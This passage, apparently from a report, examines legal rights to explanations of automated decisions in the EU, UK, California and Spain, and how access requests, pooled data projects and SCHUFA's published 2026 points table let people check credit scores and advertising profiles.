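It is unclear when people can start using the right in Article 86. The Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026, according to EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. A week earlier, an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex postponed the main rules on high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. The regulation postponed parts of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the right already exists. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, a law firm's overview of what started in August, does not mention the right.

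In practice the right is probably of little use before December 2027, because the postponed provisions include the definition of a high-risk system and the deployer's duty to tell people that it is using one. Article 111(2) also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new start date from everything in the Act except the prohibited practices, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption appears to cover Article 86, so a bank that does not significantly change its scoring system's design might never owe an explanation under that article. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

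### The United Kingdom after the 2025 Act

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Controllers making automated decisions are no longer limited to Article 22's three exceptions and can rely on most of the ordinary legal grounds, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. But they must tell the person about the decision, and the person keeps the rights to comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention.

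A decision counts as purely automated if no human had "meaningful involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how much the decision relies on profiling. This makes it harder for a lender to avoid the safeguards by having a clerk approve every score, but it is still hard for outsiders to establish how much the clerk influenced the decision.

The British right of access still includes information about the logic involved, so the written rules for the procedure check are much the same as in the EU. But British courts are not bound by *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and may only take it into account. The Act also requires controllers to make only reasonable and proportionate searches for a person's data, which slightly weakens the input check. It lets a court inspect disputed information before deciding whether the person may see it, much like the closed review that the CJEU requires. The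 lawfulness check has changed most because fewer automated decisions are now unlawful.

### Inferences and automated decisions in California

The CJEU took years to work out whether an inference is personal data, but the California Consumer Privacy Act defines personal information to include inferences drawn from other data to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour, intelligence or aptitudes. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, concluded that a company must disclose such inferences on request even if it generated them itself, but need not reveal the algorithm behind them if that is a trade secret.

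A Californian can thus find out that a retailer has labelled her a new parent, and because the label is personal information, she can also ask the retailer to correct it. This lets her check, in a limited way, the soundness of inferences about things she already knows, but not of predictions. The statute also largely exempts data governed by the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so it helps more with advertising profiles than with credit scores.

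Regulations in force since January 2026 add a right of access to automated decision-making. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Significant decisions concern matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but not advertising. On request, the business must explain the purpose, the outcome, and enough of the logic for the person to understand how the technology turned their information into an output. The explanation "may" include the parameters and the output itself. A business can leave out trade secrets without first submitting them to an authority or court, which the CJEU requires. The right also does not apply if the case is reviewed by a human who understands the output and has the authority to overrule it.

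California law helps a little more with the preference check. People can set their browser to signal that they object to the sale of their data. Since January 2026, a website must display whether it has processed that signal, but this notice is only the company's own statement.

### Telling workers the rules in Spain

Spain requires employers to explain their algorithmic systems before anything has gone wrong. In September 2026, the Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social (2026) announced Royal Decree 723/2026 in *El Gobierno aprueba blindar el derecho a la información de las condiciones*. The decree, in force since 5 October, gives workers access to the algorithmic criteria and rules that determine their working conditions. Rijo (2026) reports in *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms* that an employer must tell each worker in writing that such a system exists.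 If the system contributes to decisions on matters such as pay, hours, tasks, promotion or dismissal, the employer must also explain its guidelines, criteria and operating rules.

New employees must receive this information before they start, and the employer must announce any change by the day it takes effect. Existing employees can request it and should have an answer within 30 working days. An employer can cover some other items by referring to a statute or collective agreement, but it must explicitly state the algorithmic rules.

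Suppose a delivery company states under the decree that riders who accept at least 90% of orders choose their shifts first. A rider who accepted 94% and still chose last has grounds for a complaint, unlike the refused applicants in Germany and Austria before they went to court. To check whether the company followed its stated procedure, she also needs her own recorded acceptance rate, which she has to get through an access request under the GDPR.

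A law published in the BOE (2021), Spain's official gazette, entitles works councils to the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions. A works council can check more than a single worker can, because it can collect records from many riders, with their agreement, and look for cases that contradict the stated rule. The Vienna court's expert wanted to do a similar check with 25 strangers' credit files. The trade union confederation CCOO argues that employers must disclose the information without waiting to be asked. None of this obliges the employer to show that its criteria measure good work.

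### The source code of BOSCO

Individual explanations leave each person to find the fault in her own case. Spain's Supreme Court allowed a different approach in a judgment of 11 September 2025 (number 1119/2025), which ordered the government to disclose the source code of its BOSCO program, meaning the instructions as the developers wrote them. Electricity suppliers use BOSCO to check whether a household qualifies for a discount on its bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, had asked for information about the program in 2018. From the technical documents and test results it obtained, Civio concluded that BOSCO was refusing people who were entitled to the discount. The government withheld the source code, and two lower courts agreed. The Supreme Court held that neither copyright nor the risk to security outweighed the public interest in seeing how the state decides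 on people's rights.

Source code can reveal errors that a refusal letter would not. Suppose the rules grant the discount to households with an income up to and including a certain limit, but the program tests whether income is below the limit. A household exactly at the limit would receive a letter saying it did not meet the income condition, and would probably believe it. A programmer could find the mistake by comparing one line of code with the decree, even if nobody had complained. She could look for other errors by running the program on made-up households. The code also shows which data the program requests, which helps with part of the lawfulness check.

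But the code contains no applicant's data. If the tax office supplies last year's income or somebody else's, correct code will produce a wrong refusal, and only the applicant's own records will reveal the error. The code also doesn't show whether it is the version in use. The ministry could publish a corrected program while suppliers continued to use the old one, or the program could read the income limit from an unpublished settings file. To connect the code to a particular refusal, an outsider would need a record of the version, settings and inputs used that day.

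BOSCO is also an unusually easy case. It applies written legal conditions, so its code contains practically the whole rule, and its soundness depends on whether the code matches the decree. The code for a credit model fitted to past repayments may just load a file of weights, and someone who had the code without that file would learn little about why anyone was refused. The judgment also rests on Spain's freedom of information law, which gives people access to what public bodies hold, so CK could not have used such a law to obtain a private credit agency's formula.

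### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the EU's digital laws, would also change the GDPR's rules on access and automated decisions. Under the proposed Article 12(5), a controller could refuse or charge for an access request if the person was abusing her rights for purposes other than protecting her data. The proposed Article 22 would let a controller automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

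The first change would do more harm to people's ability to check inferences. Applicants who request their scores to compare them, or to gather evidence for a lawsuit, could face the argument that their purpose is not to protect their data. They could reply that the right of access is meant for checking whether a score is accurate, but they would have to win that argument before seeing the score. The change to Article 22 would make more automated decisions lawful, but people would keep the right to an explanation of them.

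Neither change was law in early December 2026. The part of the package that amended the AI Act went ahead separately and entered into force in July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The member states agreed their position on the GDPR part on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports that three-way negotiations with the Parliament and the Commission come next. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores them on privacy.

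## What people learned from access requests and advertising profiles

In early 2018 two campaign groups asked people in Germany to request their SCHUFA reports and upload the replies to a shared collection called OpenSCHUFA. The groups hoped to work out the agency's secret formula by comparing thousands of reports. The proposed Article 12(5) of the GDPR might have let SCHUFA refuse such requests.

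### OpenSCHUFA

People sent more than 30,000 requests to SCHUFA through the project and donated more than 3,000 reports, according to the Open Knowledge Foundation, which ran the project with the group AlgorithmWatch. According to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box*, data journalists at Spiegel Online and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed about 2,000 of the reports.

About nine in ten requests therefore yielded nothing for the project. CJR's *What a report from Germany teaches us about investigating algorithms* (2019) gives the practical reasons. SCHUFA took several weeks to reply and sent its reports on paper. Donors usually photographed them with their phones, and the journalists extracted the figures with text recognition software. To keep donors anonymous, the project had not collected email addresses, so it could not remind anyone to upload a report.

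The journalists' most reliable finding was that a person's score could differ between versions of the SCHUFA score. SCHUFA had released four versions since 1997, and some of its customers were still using old ones. The donated reports listed several versions for the same person, which let the journalists compare them. In one case, versions 2 and 3 differed by up to 10 per cent, so someone could look like a good or a mediocre risk depending on which version her bank bought.

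This finding compares two versions of the model on each person's file, so it doesn't need a representative sample. It doesn't prove that either version was wrong, since two models can both be right about large groups and still disagree about one person. But Köppen's *Why Algorithmic Accountability Reporting Is So Important* points out that SCHUFA's own website described the newer versions as more accurate. That makes it hard to justify supplying the older ones. According to CJR, SCHUFA had decided to retire version 1 in June 2018 and version 2 a year later.

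Other findings are weaker, including the Open Knowledge Foundation's conclusion that SCHUFA's scoring procedure was "broken". Many donors had poor scores although SCHUFA held nothing negative about them. This does not show that the procedure was broken, because a person who has never missed a payment may still resemble people who often miss payments. The donated reports also contained no data on later repayments, which would be needed to test the scores.

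The journalists also found that SCHUFA held at most three pieces of business information on almost a quarter of the people in the dataset. It still gave scores to two decimal places, such as 97.41%. *Neue Diskussion um die Schufa-Scores* (2018), in the banking trade magazine *bank und markt*, replied that a rule requiring, say, 100 pieces of information would leave young people without a score, and so without credit. This is a fair defence of scoring people on little information, but it doesn't justify reporting their scores to two decimal places.

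### Why the formula stayed secret

Nobody worked out SCHUFA's scoring formula. The magazine *bank und markt* attributed this to the small sample, which SCHUFA calculated at 0.0042% of the 67.5 million people in its records. The percentage is a poor argument, because a sample's precision depends on its size and hardly at all on its share of the population. A few thousand randomly chosen people would have been enough for good estimates of average scores.

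But the donors were not randomly chosen. The project acknowledged that they came mainly from certain social groups, and the magazine suspected that many had joined because they were unhappy with their scores. An average from such a group is weak evidence about Germans in general.

Missing information was also a problem. AlgorithmWatch's *OpenSCHUFA* told potential data donors that the upload page asked for details such as age, gender, income, postcode and recent moves, but that every answer was voluntary. Even complete answers would not have shown which of these details SCHUFA used.

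In the reports, young men and people who moved often appeared to have lower scores. The Open Knowledge Foundation admitted that it could not say how much each factor counted, or whether SCHUFA considered them separately or in combination. The invented lender's formula shows why this is difficult. It has no term for age, but a 22-year-old with 2 years at her address and a 3-year-old account scores 500 + 20 + 60 = 580, while a 50-year-old with 12 years at his address and a 20-year-old account scores 500 + 120 + 400 = 1,020. Anyone who pooled such scores would see what looked like a strong effect of age. To separate the effect of age from that of account age, an investigator would need young people with old accounts, and there are very few of them.

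Even a real age effect would not prove that the score is unsound. bank und markt notes that young men are more often over-indebted according to all the debt statistics, so a lower average score for them may be accurate. That would not settle whether lenders should count the group's average against an individual young man.

Although the GDPR strengthened the right of access, SCHUFA told people less after the law began to apply in May 2018, and in particular left out the scores from different versions. This ended the supply of usable reports, on which the best finding depended. The Open Knowledge Foundation could no longer use new donations and dropped its plan to recruit people from groups that were missing from the sample.

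SCHUFA has since introduced a new score that people can recalculate, but its replies to access requests still have gaps. According to banking.vision, SCHUFA told the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung in 2026 that the data copies it provides under Article 15 do not list historical data separately.

### A second attempt in Austria

In 2025 noyb, the group behind the KSV1870 complaint, used the same method on CRIF, another large Austrian credit agency. Participants gave noyb powers of attorney so that it could make the access requests for them, which avoided the problem of lost replies. Asghari, van Biemen and Warnier had already suggested delegated requests in *Amplifying Privacy* (2021), as an alternative to recruiting people and guiding each of them through the process.

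CRIF answered in August 2025. noyb's *Over 40,000 CRIF queries* (2025) reports that the replies covered 2,440 people and more than 28,000 scores, on a scale from 250 to 700. Women averaged 547 points and men 522. The average was 523 in Vienna and 530 outside the three largest cities. Scores rose by about 2.6 points per year of age.

These averages present the same difficulty as OpenSCHUFA. The press release states that age appears to have the greatest influence, but it also quotes noyb's chairman, Max Schrems, as saying that the score depends mainly on address data and that age and gender matter little. The published figures are not enough to determine which account is right. A 40-year age difference corresponds to about 104 points, far more than the gap between Vienna and the countryside. But scores vary considerably within cities, so the street someone lives on could matter much more than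 the city.

A data leak at partners of another agency, Infoscore, revealed the kind of information both pooling projects had been looking for, which is how many points a system awards for each characteristic. According to heise online's *Major data leak*, the activist Lilith Wittmann learned from it that a 50-year-old gets 15 points more than a 25-year-old and that women get 11 points more than men. People registered at a prison or a homeless shelter get a very bad score because of their address.

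The Austrian project had more success in checking whether CRIF's processing was lawful. CRIF's replies named the sources of its address data, chiefly three companies that sell addresses. Under Austrian law, noyb argues, such companies may sell them only for marketing. Together, the 2,440 replies showed that getting addresses from these companies was CRIF's normal practice, which a single reply could not have shown. They also named telephone companies and banks as sources, although these had told noyb that they only retrieved data from CRIF. According to noyb's *Oberster Gerichtshof*, Austria's Supreme Court has held that CRIF's collection of data from address publishers breaches the GDPR's rule against using data for incompatible purposes.

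It is still an open question whether CRIF's scores are sound. According to noyb, CRIF has no financial information on about 90% of the people it scores and uses only their age, gender and address. In a letter to its business customers, CRIF calls the score "scientifically grounded" and highly effective at limiting the risk of default. Schrems accepts that individual errors prove little about the system, and says in noyb's *CRIF has a ‘score’ for almost everyone in Austria* that a scientific test needs data from thousands of people.

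A professor of financial mathematics is therefore helping the group compare the scores with participants' actual finances. noyb's *CRIF case shows* described this work as almost complete, but no final result appears to have been published by early December 2026. The comparison will have limits. Someone with a low income may pay every bill on time, so a score can be unrelated to income and still predict defaults. A full test would require records of who later failed to pay. The participants were also volunteers, and noyb, which is analysing their data, has an interest in the outcome. It applied for an injunction against CRIF on 9 June 2026 and planned a class action for later that year, according to News.at's *Datenschützer von Noyb klagen Kreditauskunftei CRIF* (2026).

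### How organisations answer access requests

Both projects dealt with a single company that at least replied. Two field studies from the last years before the GDPR tested a wider range of organisations under older laws that already gave people a right of access.

For *Shattering one-way mirrors* (2018), Ausloos and Dewitte sent access requests to about 60 online services in the first half of 2017. After five months and repeated reminders, 74% had responded. One employee explained a delay by saying "I can't manage to motivate the developers". No service gave a complete answer at the first attempt. The researchers rated 67% of the responses insufficient and 22% satisfactory. Some services deleted the requester's account when she had asked only to see her data.

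In *Collectively exercising the right of access* (Mahieu, Asghari and van Eeten, 2018), seven people, including two of the researchers, sent 106 requests, mostly to Dutch organisations, including the tax authority, municipalities, shops and telephone companies. About 80% eventually answered, but only 22% answered every part of the request. Many listed categories such as "medical data" instead of the data itself. The participants gave the completeness of the replies an average grade of 2.1 on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

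Neither sample was random, and both were too small for firm comparisons between industries. We also learn little about inferences from either study. The letters in the Dutch study were requests for the data, its origin, purpose and recipients, but not for the logic of automated processing. Ausloos and Dewitte checked whether responses were complete by comparing them with what users had entered when they registered and with the trackers on each website, so a service could have done quite well while withholding every inference it had made.

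Such an omission is hard for a person to notice. The Hague's public library sent one participant in the Dutch study a screenshot of a tab headed "borrower registration". She could not tell whether there were other tabs, perhaps with a profile of her reading interests.

An organisation may also make an inference without keeping it. In a case described by noyb, a man received a CRIF score of 446, but when he asked CRIF for his data, it replied that it had none. noyb's lawyer suspected that CRIF had calculated the score from the name, address and date of birth in an energy supplier's query. If so, the reply may have been true, but it still gave him no input to correct.

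The best evidence on whether organisations explain the logic involved in automated decisions is a survey in *The right of access in automated decision-making* (Custers and Heijne, 2022). It collected questionnaires from data protection authorities in 21 European countries and interviews with experts from seven privacy organisations. Respondents thought organisations should provide most kinds of information about the logic, but said organisations rarely or never did. Organisations often cited trade secrets. The survey recorded the impressions of people who handle complaints, so it doesn't measure how often a typical request fails. It was also conducted in 2020 and 2021, and organisations' replies may have improved since the CJEU's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

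A detailed reply to an access request can be almost as hard to use as an empty one. In *Getting Data Subject Rights Right*, a submission to the EU's data protection authorities, Ausloos, Mahieu and Veale say that Spotify sent one of them 845 megabytes of text covering six months of technical records. The entry for adding one song to a playlist was 171 lines long, with many blank descriptions and unreadable values. They recommend that companies supply such raw data in full, because a summary could hide something, but also give people tools to understand it. They object to PDF files and screenshots because people cannot easily extract data from them for analysis.

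### Comparing replies

The Dutch study's most useful idea is that people can check one reply against another. Amsterdam's Schiphol airport sent four participants the same letter, stating that it had no personal data about them, although one had asked about a specific flight and another about tracking through the airport's Wi-Fi. An earlier study had praised a single letter from Schiphol as transparent, and only comparing letters revealed that it was a standard reply.

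Persistence also helped. The Dutch employee insurance agency first told one participant that it used none of her data. After she replied that its own website described records on every employee in the country, the agency sent her many pages, including details of her income.

Pooling access requests is now an established method. *Harnessing the collective potential of GDPR access rights* lists about 30 cases in which campaigners, journalists or individuals have done so. Dewitte and Ausloos's *Chronicling GDPR Transparency Rights in Practice* (2024) describes access as a much-used right, exercised for example by ride-hailing drivers. But *Data subject rights as a research methodology*, a review of 32 studies, finds that most aimed to measure whether organisations comply with the law. There is much less research on whether the disclosed inferences are correct.

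The most recent figures on response rates are for data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people they usually don't deal with directly. In tests under California's privacy law, *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025) found that brokers answered 42.4% of requests sent by email and 71.5% of those made through web forms. *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026) found that the brokers that do comply with the law fulfil a high proportion of requests.

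A reply to a request does not always show that anyone looked at the data. *Let My Data Go* (2026) sent brokers deletion requests in the names of invented people. Many brokers replied that they had deleted the data, although there was none to delete. A real person who received the same reply would have had no reason to doubt it.

### Are advertising profiles accurate?

Advertising platforms show users some of their inferences without a formal request, so researchers can ask people whether the inferences are right. Most of these studies date from 2018 and 2019 and describe systems that have since changed. For example, Google replaced its Ad Settings page in 2022, and Oracle closed its advertising business in 2024.

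*The Accuracy of the Demographic Inferences Shown on Google's Ad Settings* (Tschantz, Egelman, Choi and colleagues, 2018) compared the age and gender that Google displayed with the answers of 501 survey participants. Google often displayed no inference, but the inferences it did display were usually correct.

Interests were much less accurate. For *Quantity vs. Quality* (2019), Bashir, Farooq, Shahid and colleagues recruited 220 people to install a browser extension that collected their interest profiles from Google, Facebook and two data companies, Oracle BlueKai and Nielsen eXelate. Participants considered only about a quarter of the interests strongly relevant to them. American users were more positive in *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (2019), a Pew Research Center survey by Hitlin and Rainie. After looking at the page where Facebook listed their categories, 59% said the categories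 reflected their real lives fairly well and 27% disagreed. Both results can be true because people can recognise themselves in a list as a whole while finding most of its entries irrelevant.

Facebook's page did not show the information the company obtained from data brokers. Venkatadri, Sapiezynski, Redmiles and colleagues (2019) therefore bought advertisements aimed at particular broker categories and checked which of 183 volunteers received them, in *Auditing Offline Data Brokers via Facebook's Advertising Platform*. The volunteers said that at least 40% of the attributes were not accurate at all, and even financial information was often wrong.

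In *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling?*, Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019) tested more than 90 audience segments that 19 data brokers sell to advertisers. On average, the brokers identified men correctly only about 42% of the time, which is worse than random selection if half the users are men. For single attributes, the segments improved on random selection by 0% to 77%. If 20% of all users have the desired attribute, a 77% improvement means that about 35% of the selected users have it, so nearly two thirds of the labels would be wrong.

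In a later study, *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (2024), Neumann, Tucker, Kaplan and colleagues ran five field tests with 15 brokers and found that accuracy depended mainly on who was being profiled. Brokers were more likely to have profiles of wealthier people, and those profiles were more likely to be accurate. One explanation is that people with lower incomes own fewer devices and spend less time online, so brokers have less data about them. An average accuracy figure may therefore overstate accuracy for people with lower incomes, for whom a mistake can do the most harm.

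### Why a label is easier to check than its origin

People know their own gender and age, so a woman labelled "male, 25–34" can see that the label is wrong. She can check its soundness better than any authority can. Interests are harder to judge, because a person labelled "interested in running" may have bought shoes for her son, and she may disagree with the advertiser about what counts as an interest. People have no comparable knowledge about predictions such as credit scores, so accuracy studies of this kind work for advertising but not for credit.

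Even when a label in her advertising profile is obvious, a woman does not know how the company arrived at it. "Male" might come from her browsing history, a broker's file or a brother who uses the same computer. Even if a label is correct, the company could have guessed it or derived it from data it was not allowed to use. Bashir and colleagues tried to trace interests to their origin using the browsing histories that their browser extension had collected, but participants' recent browsing could explain fewer than one in ten of the interests.

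In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Andreou, Venkatadri, Goga and colleagues (2018) tested Facebook's explanations of why users see particular advertisements. They bought advertisements aimed at 35 volunteers and compared the targeting criteria they had chosen with what Facebook told the volunteers under "Why am I seeing this?".

The explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. If an advertisement targeted several attributes, Facebook named at most one, and it tended to pick the most common. For an advertisement aimed at people interested in both running and a rare illness, the explanation would mention running and omit the illness, which the recipient would most want to know about. She could confirm that she likes running and would have no reason to ask further. The researchers noticed such omissions only because they had placed the advertisements.

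## A credit score that people can recalculate

On 17 March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a new credit score and published the points behind it so that people can work out their own scores. OpenSCHUFA volunteers had tried and failed to reconstruct an earlier formula eight years before. According to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*, a guide for bank customers, the old score used about 250 pieces of data and the new one uses twelve criteria. SCHUFA awards points for each criterion and adds them up to give a score between 100 and 999. It tells consumers that they see the same score as companies for the first time, and calls it the first completely transparent score in the world.

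CK spent years in court trying to get a calculation like this from an Austrian agency. The new score shows roughly how much she could have checked if she had received one.

### How the points add up

Payment defaults affect the score most. According to Expatica, a guide for foreigners in Germany, someone with no defaults gets 264 points and someone who has settled a default gets 100. SCHUFA says that anyone with an unsettled default gets no score.

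SCHUFA also gives people more points the longer they have had their current address, oldest bank contract and oldest credit card. The current address brings nothing in the first seven months and 6 points after that. The points then rise every year to 63 in the tenth year, with further steps to 75 at 15 years and 94 at 20. The oldest bank contract brings 12 points after one year, 23 after four, 49 after ten and 69 after 20. The oldest credit card brings up to 81 points. People with no card get 24, but those whose first card is less than six months old get nothing. People who have not applied for or opened a current account or credit card in the past twelve months get 117 points. One application or opening reduces this to 82, two reduce it to 44, and three or more reduce it to zero.

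Take an invented woman who has never missed a payment, has no credit card and opened one new current account this year.

| Criterion | Possible points | Her record | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100 to 264 | none | 264 |
| Age of current address | 0 to 94 | 15½ years | 75 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0 to 69 | 10½ years | 49 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0 to 81 | no card | 24 |
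| Inquiries and new contracts for accounts and cards | 0 to 117 | one | 82 |
| Subtotal | | | 494 |

Seven criteria are still missing. One is the age of her most recent line of credit, worth up to 36 points according to *SCHUFA 2026 update*, a blog post by the money transfer company Profee. If the maximum points for all twelve criteria add up to 999, the missing seven are worth at most 374, so her score must be between 494 and 868. She would fill in the missing criteria in the same way.

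People need to know the detailed rules to recalculate their score. SCHUFA waits 30 extra days before moving an address into the next yearly category, so someone who moved in one year and 20 days ago still gets 6 points. If he didn't know this rule, he would think he had found a mistake. SCHUFA also counts several inquiries within 28 days as one, which protects people who compare offers before opening an account.

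### Errors that the tables reveal

Suppose SCHUFA has recorded that the woman moved in eight months ago instead of 15½ years ago. She gets 6 points for her address rather than 75, and her subtotal drops from 494 to 425. She can see the wrong date, correct it and work out exactly how many points she lost. The input check works best in a case like this, because she can also see from the tables which entries are worth checking first.

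She can also check the procedure. If her data is right but SCHUFA's software gives her 57 points for the address, she can see that the published figure is 75. Unlike the applicants in the first invented example, who had to compare scores to find out which weight was wrong, she doesn't need anyone else's data, because SCHUFA has published every step. She does need the score as it stood on the day a company requested it, since the ages of her address and contracts change over time.

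She can also work out for herself how a decision would change her score. If she takes out her first credit card two months after opening the account, she loses the 24 points for having no card. The card is also her second event of the year, which lowers her points for that criterion from 82 to 44. On these two criteria alone, her score falls by 62 points at first. Just over a year later, the application no longer counts and the card earns her 23 points, so her score is only one point lower than if she had never taken it out.

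Credit agencies have long argued that people would game a published formula. SCHUFA's tables suggest that some criteria are easier to game than others. People can easily put off applying for a card, but they can't quickly acquire a 20-year-old bank contract.

Publishing the criteria helps a little with the lawfulness check. The consumer guide Biallo reports that SCHUFA says it does not use a person's age, sex, origin or name, and none of the criteria in the table above uses them directly. Age still has an indirect effect, as it did in the invented lender's formula. A 22-year-old who opened his first account at 18 gets 23 of the 69 points for his oldest bank contract, however carefully he manages his money. Readers can easily see this effect in the tables, but they cannot tell from them whether SCHUFA obtained a particular entry lawfully or respected anyone's objection to its use.

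### A correct sum and a sound score

Recalculating a score tests whether SCHUFA followed its table, but validating the score requires testing whether people with more points default less often. Suppose SCHUFA had reversed the points for addresses, giving 94 to people who have just moved in and none to those who have stayed 20 years. Everyone could still recalculate their score and get the same result as SCHUFA. But if SCHUFA's claim about addresses is true, the scores would predict defaults less well than before.

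The points come from a statistical model. While the new score was still in development, SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, said that it would continue to use logistic regression and not artificial intelligence, as heise online's *NextGen Scoring* reports. Logistic regression estimates the probability p of an event, here that someone pays, from a sum:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

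Each x describes something in the person's file, and software calculates the weights b that make the estimates fit the records of past customers as closely as possible. A company can then multiply the terms by a convenient number and round them to get a table of points.

The multiplier determines how much each point changes the estimated risk of default. Suppose the woman's chance of default is 5%, which means odds of 19 to 1 that she pays. If 69 points double the odds, the wrong address date cuts them to 9.5 to 1 and raises her estimated chance of default to about 9.5%. If doubling the odds takes 138 points, her estimated chance rises only to about 6.9%. The table of points would be the same in both cases. The older base score was a percentage, which somebody could compare with later payments. SCHUFA says it dropped percentages for clarity, and points are easier to add, but nobody can compare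 a score of 695 points with later payments in this way unless SCHUFA also gives the default rate that goes with it.

SCHUFA does give reasons for its criteria. It writes that, according to "the statistics", people who have lived somewhere for only a short time are more likely to get into payment difficulties. That may well be true, but readers cannot see the statistics. In slides for a German conference, Blasek (2025) welcomes the much greater clarity about the criteria, then asks whether "our statistics say" just leads from one black box into the next. The reasons also don't always address what they are meant to justify. SCHUFA explains that people without a credit card get 24 points because a card they don't have carries no credit risk. But a lender wants to know whether such people default less often on other debts than people with a new card, and that can only be determined from data.

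### How accurate is the new score?

SCHUFA does not appear to have published any figures on this. The most informative statements come from Andre Muhle, who headed the department for decision-making strategies, in the presentation that heise online covered. He said that the old industry scores used data from 2014, and that newer data alone would have improved the score significantly. But SCHUFA also removed features that it found hard to explain, such as the number of credit cards, which made the score worse at separating people who pay from people who don't. Muhle expected the overall level to stay the same.

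By SCHUFA's own account, simplifying the score involved a trade-off. A model fitted to the same new data without the simplifications would presumably have predicted defaults better, but nobody outside SCHUFA can tell by how much. One of Muhle's examples suggests what was lost. In SCHUFA's data, having up to five bank contracts was not a great risk, but the score got worse with the sixth. SCHUFA preferred factors whose risk rises steadily, because these are easier to explain.

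Muhle also promised that SCHUFA would validate the new approach again and have outside academics assess it. No such assessment appears to have been published by early December 2026. SCHUFA could publish one without revealing anyone's data, by reporting the share of people in each score band who later defaulted and how often a randomly chosen person who defaulted had a lower score than a randomly chosen person who paid. The second figure would be 50% for a score no better than chance and 100% for a perfect one.

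SCHUFA's business customers are in a much better position. banking.vision's *The Schufa shadow database*, written by a consultant to banks, explains that a bank which uses the score in a rating system approved by its supervisor must show that the score works for its own customers, typically better than the previous one. SCHUFA's general statements about quality are not enough, and the bank generally needs at least five years of data. SCHUFA therefore calculates what the new score would have been for those customers on past dates, and the bank can compare the results with who later defaulted. SCHUFA also shows its business customers the complete algorithm if they sign a confidentiality agreement, according to heise online.

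For these tests SCHUFA keeps old records, such as past loans and insolvencies, that it may have been obliged to delete. These are the historical data it leaves out of people's data copies. The Hessian data protection authority has been investigating since spring 2025 and has published no findings. The consultant warns that without such records banks would have no obvious way to validate future versions of the score. But his argument concerns tests on a particular bank's customers. He concedes that SCHUFA could develop its own models with anonymised data, and summary figures for the public would not need names either.

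### What people complained about

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), is the best evidence on how people have coped with the new score. It reviews cases that people brought to the advice centres of the federation's members between March and May. The federation chose particularly striking cases and states that they don't indicate how common such problems are, but they do show where people can get stuck even when the formula is published.

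Several people found that their ratings had dropped when the new score replaced the old one, for example from "outstanding" to "acceptable", although nothing in their finances had changed. One complained that his rating had risen under the old system, then fell sharply under the new one a day later. The tables cannot explain such a drop, because that would also require the old formula, which is still secret. SCHUFA has correctly told consumers that the old and new values are not directly comparable, but this doesn't help someone who wants to know which of his data used to count for more.

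Another man had more than €300,000 available and no debts, and felt "harmed" by a score of 695. He could use the tables to see where he lost the other 304 points. They would probably not satisfy him, because the score, as BBVA points out, is based on past contracts and does not assess a person's financial situation. His real objection is that a score that ignores his savings is a poor measure of whether he will pay, and only repayment data could show whether he is right.

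Writing to SCHUFA did not always help. One person received a general explanation that did not address his specific questions. Another reported being told only that his score was correct, which may have been true of the arithmetic, and that it could not be changed.

In the most worrying case, a man in Lower Saxony wanted SCHUFA to correct an input to his score, the age of his address. SCHUFA would do so only if he provided a registration certificate, which he would have had to pay for. Asking for proof is reasonable, because otherwise anyone could claim 20 years at the same address and gain 94 points. But the man also reported that SCHUFA had not told him where it got its date, so he couldn't trace the error to its source.

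Some complaints were about scores that were correct but seemed unfair. If someone who has had one bank account for 20 years moves to a cheaper bank, he loses all 69 points for his oldest contract once SCHUFA no longer counts the closed account, plus 35 for opening a new one. This is partly because data protection rules don't let SCHUFA use data about an ended contract indefinitely. According to vzbv, SCHUFA says it is working on solutions. People also told the advice centres that they felt forced to choose contracts with the score in mind, which is a foreseeable result of publishing the points.

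### Which score the company used

Recalculating the new score is useful to an applicant only if the company assessing the application used that score. SCHUFA first hoped to release it by the end of 2024. According to BIIA, a trade association for the business information industry, Birkholz later postponed the launch because too few companies had switched to the new score, and expected enough to have switched by the end of March 2026.

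By the middle of the year, about 25% of the companies that had used the older industry scores were using the new one, according to SCHUFA. Only eight of its 100 largest customers were among them. Large customers presumably request the most scores, so the new score's share of decisions may have been well below a quarter. SCHUFA expected about half of all customers and 25 of the largest 100 to have switched by the end of 2026, but no newer count appears to have been published. Banks usually have to notify their supervisor and get approval before switching, so SCHUFA is giving companies until the end of 2028.

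Until then, an applicant may see an excellent new score on her phone while her bank refuses her because of an old one. SCHUFA describes the old scores, which are at issue in the October 2026 judgments, only by the types of data they use and by comparison with groups of people who had similar records. Section 37a may help, and Schaaf (2026) writes in *Schufa* that since 20 November SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most. Lenders often don't tell applicants even that much. In a survey by vzbv (2025), 40% of people who had been refused a loan or a purchase by instalments said they were given no reason, and another 24% could not understand the reason they got.

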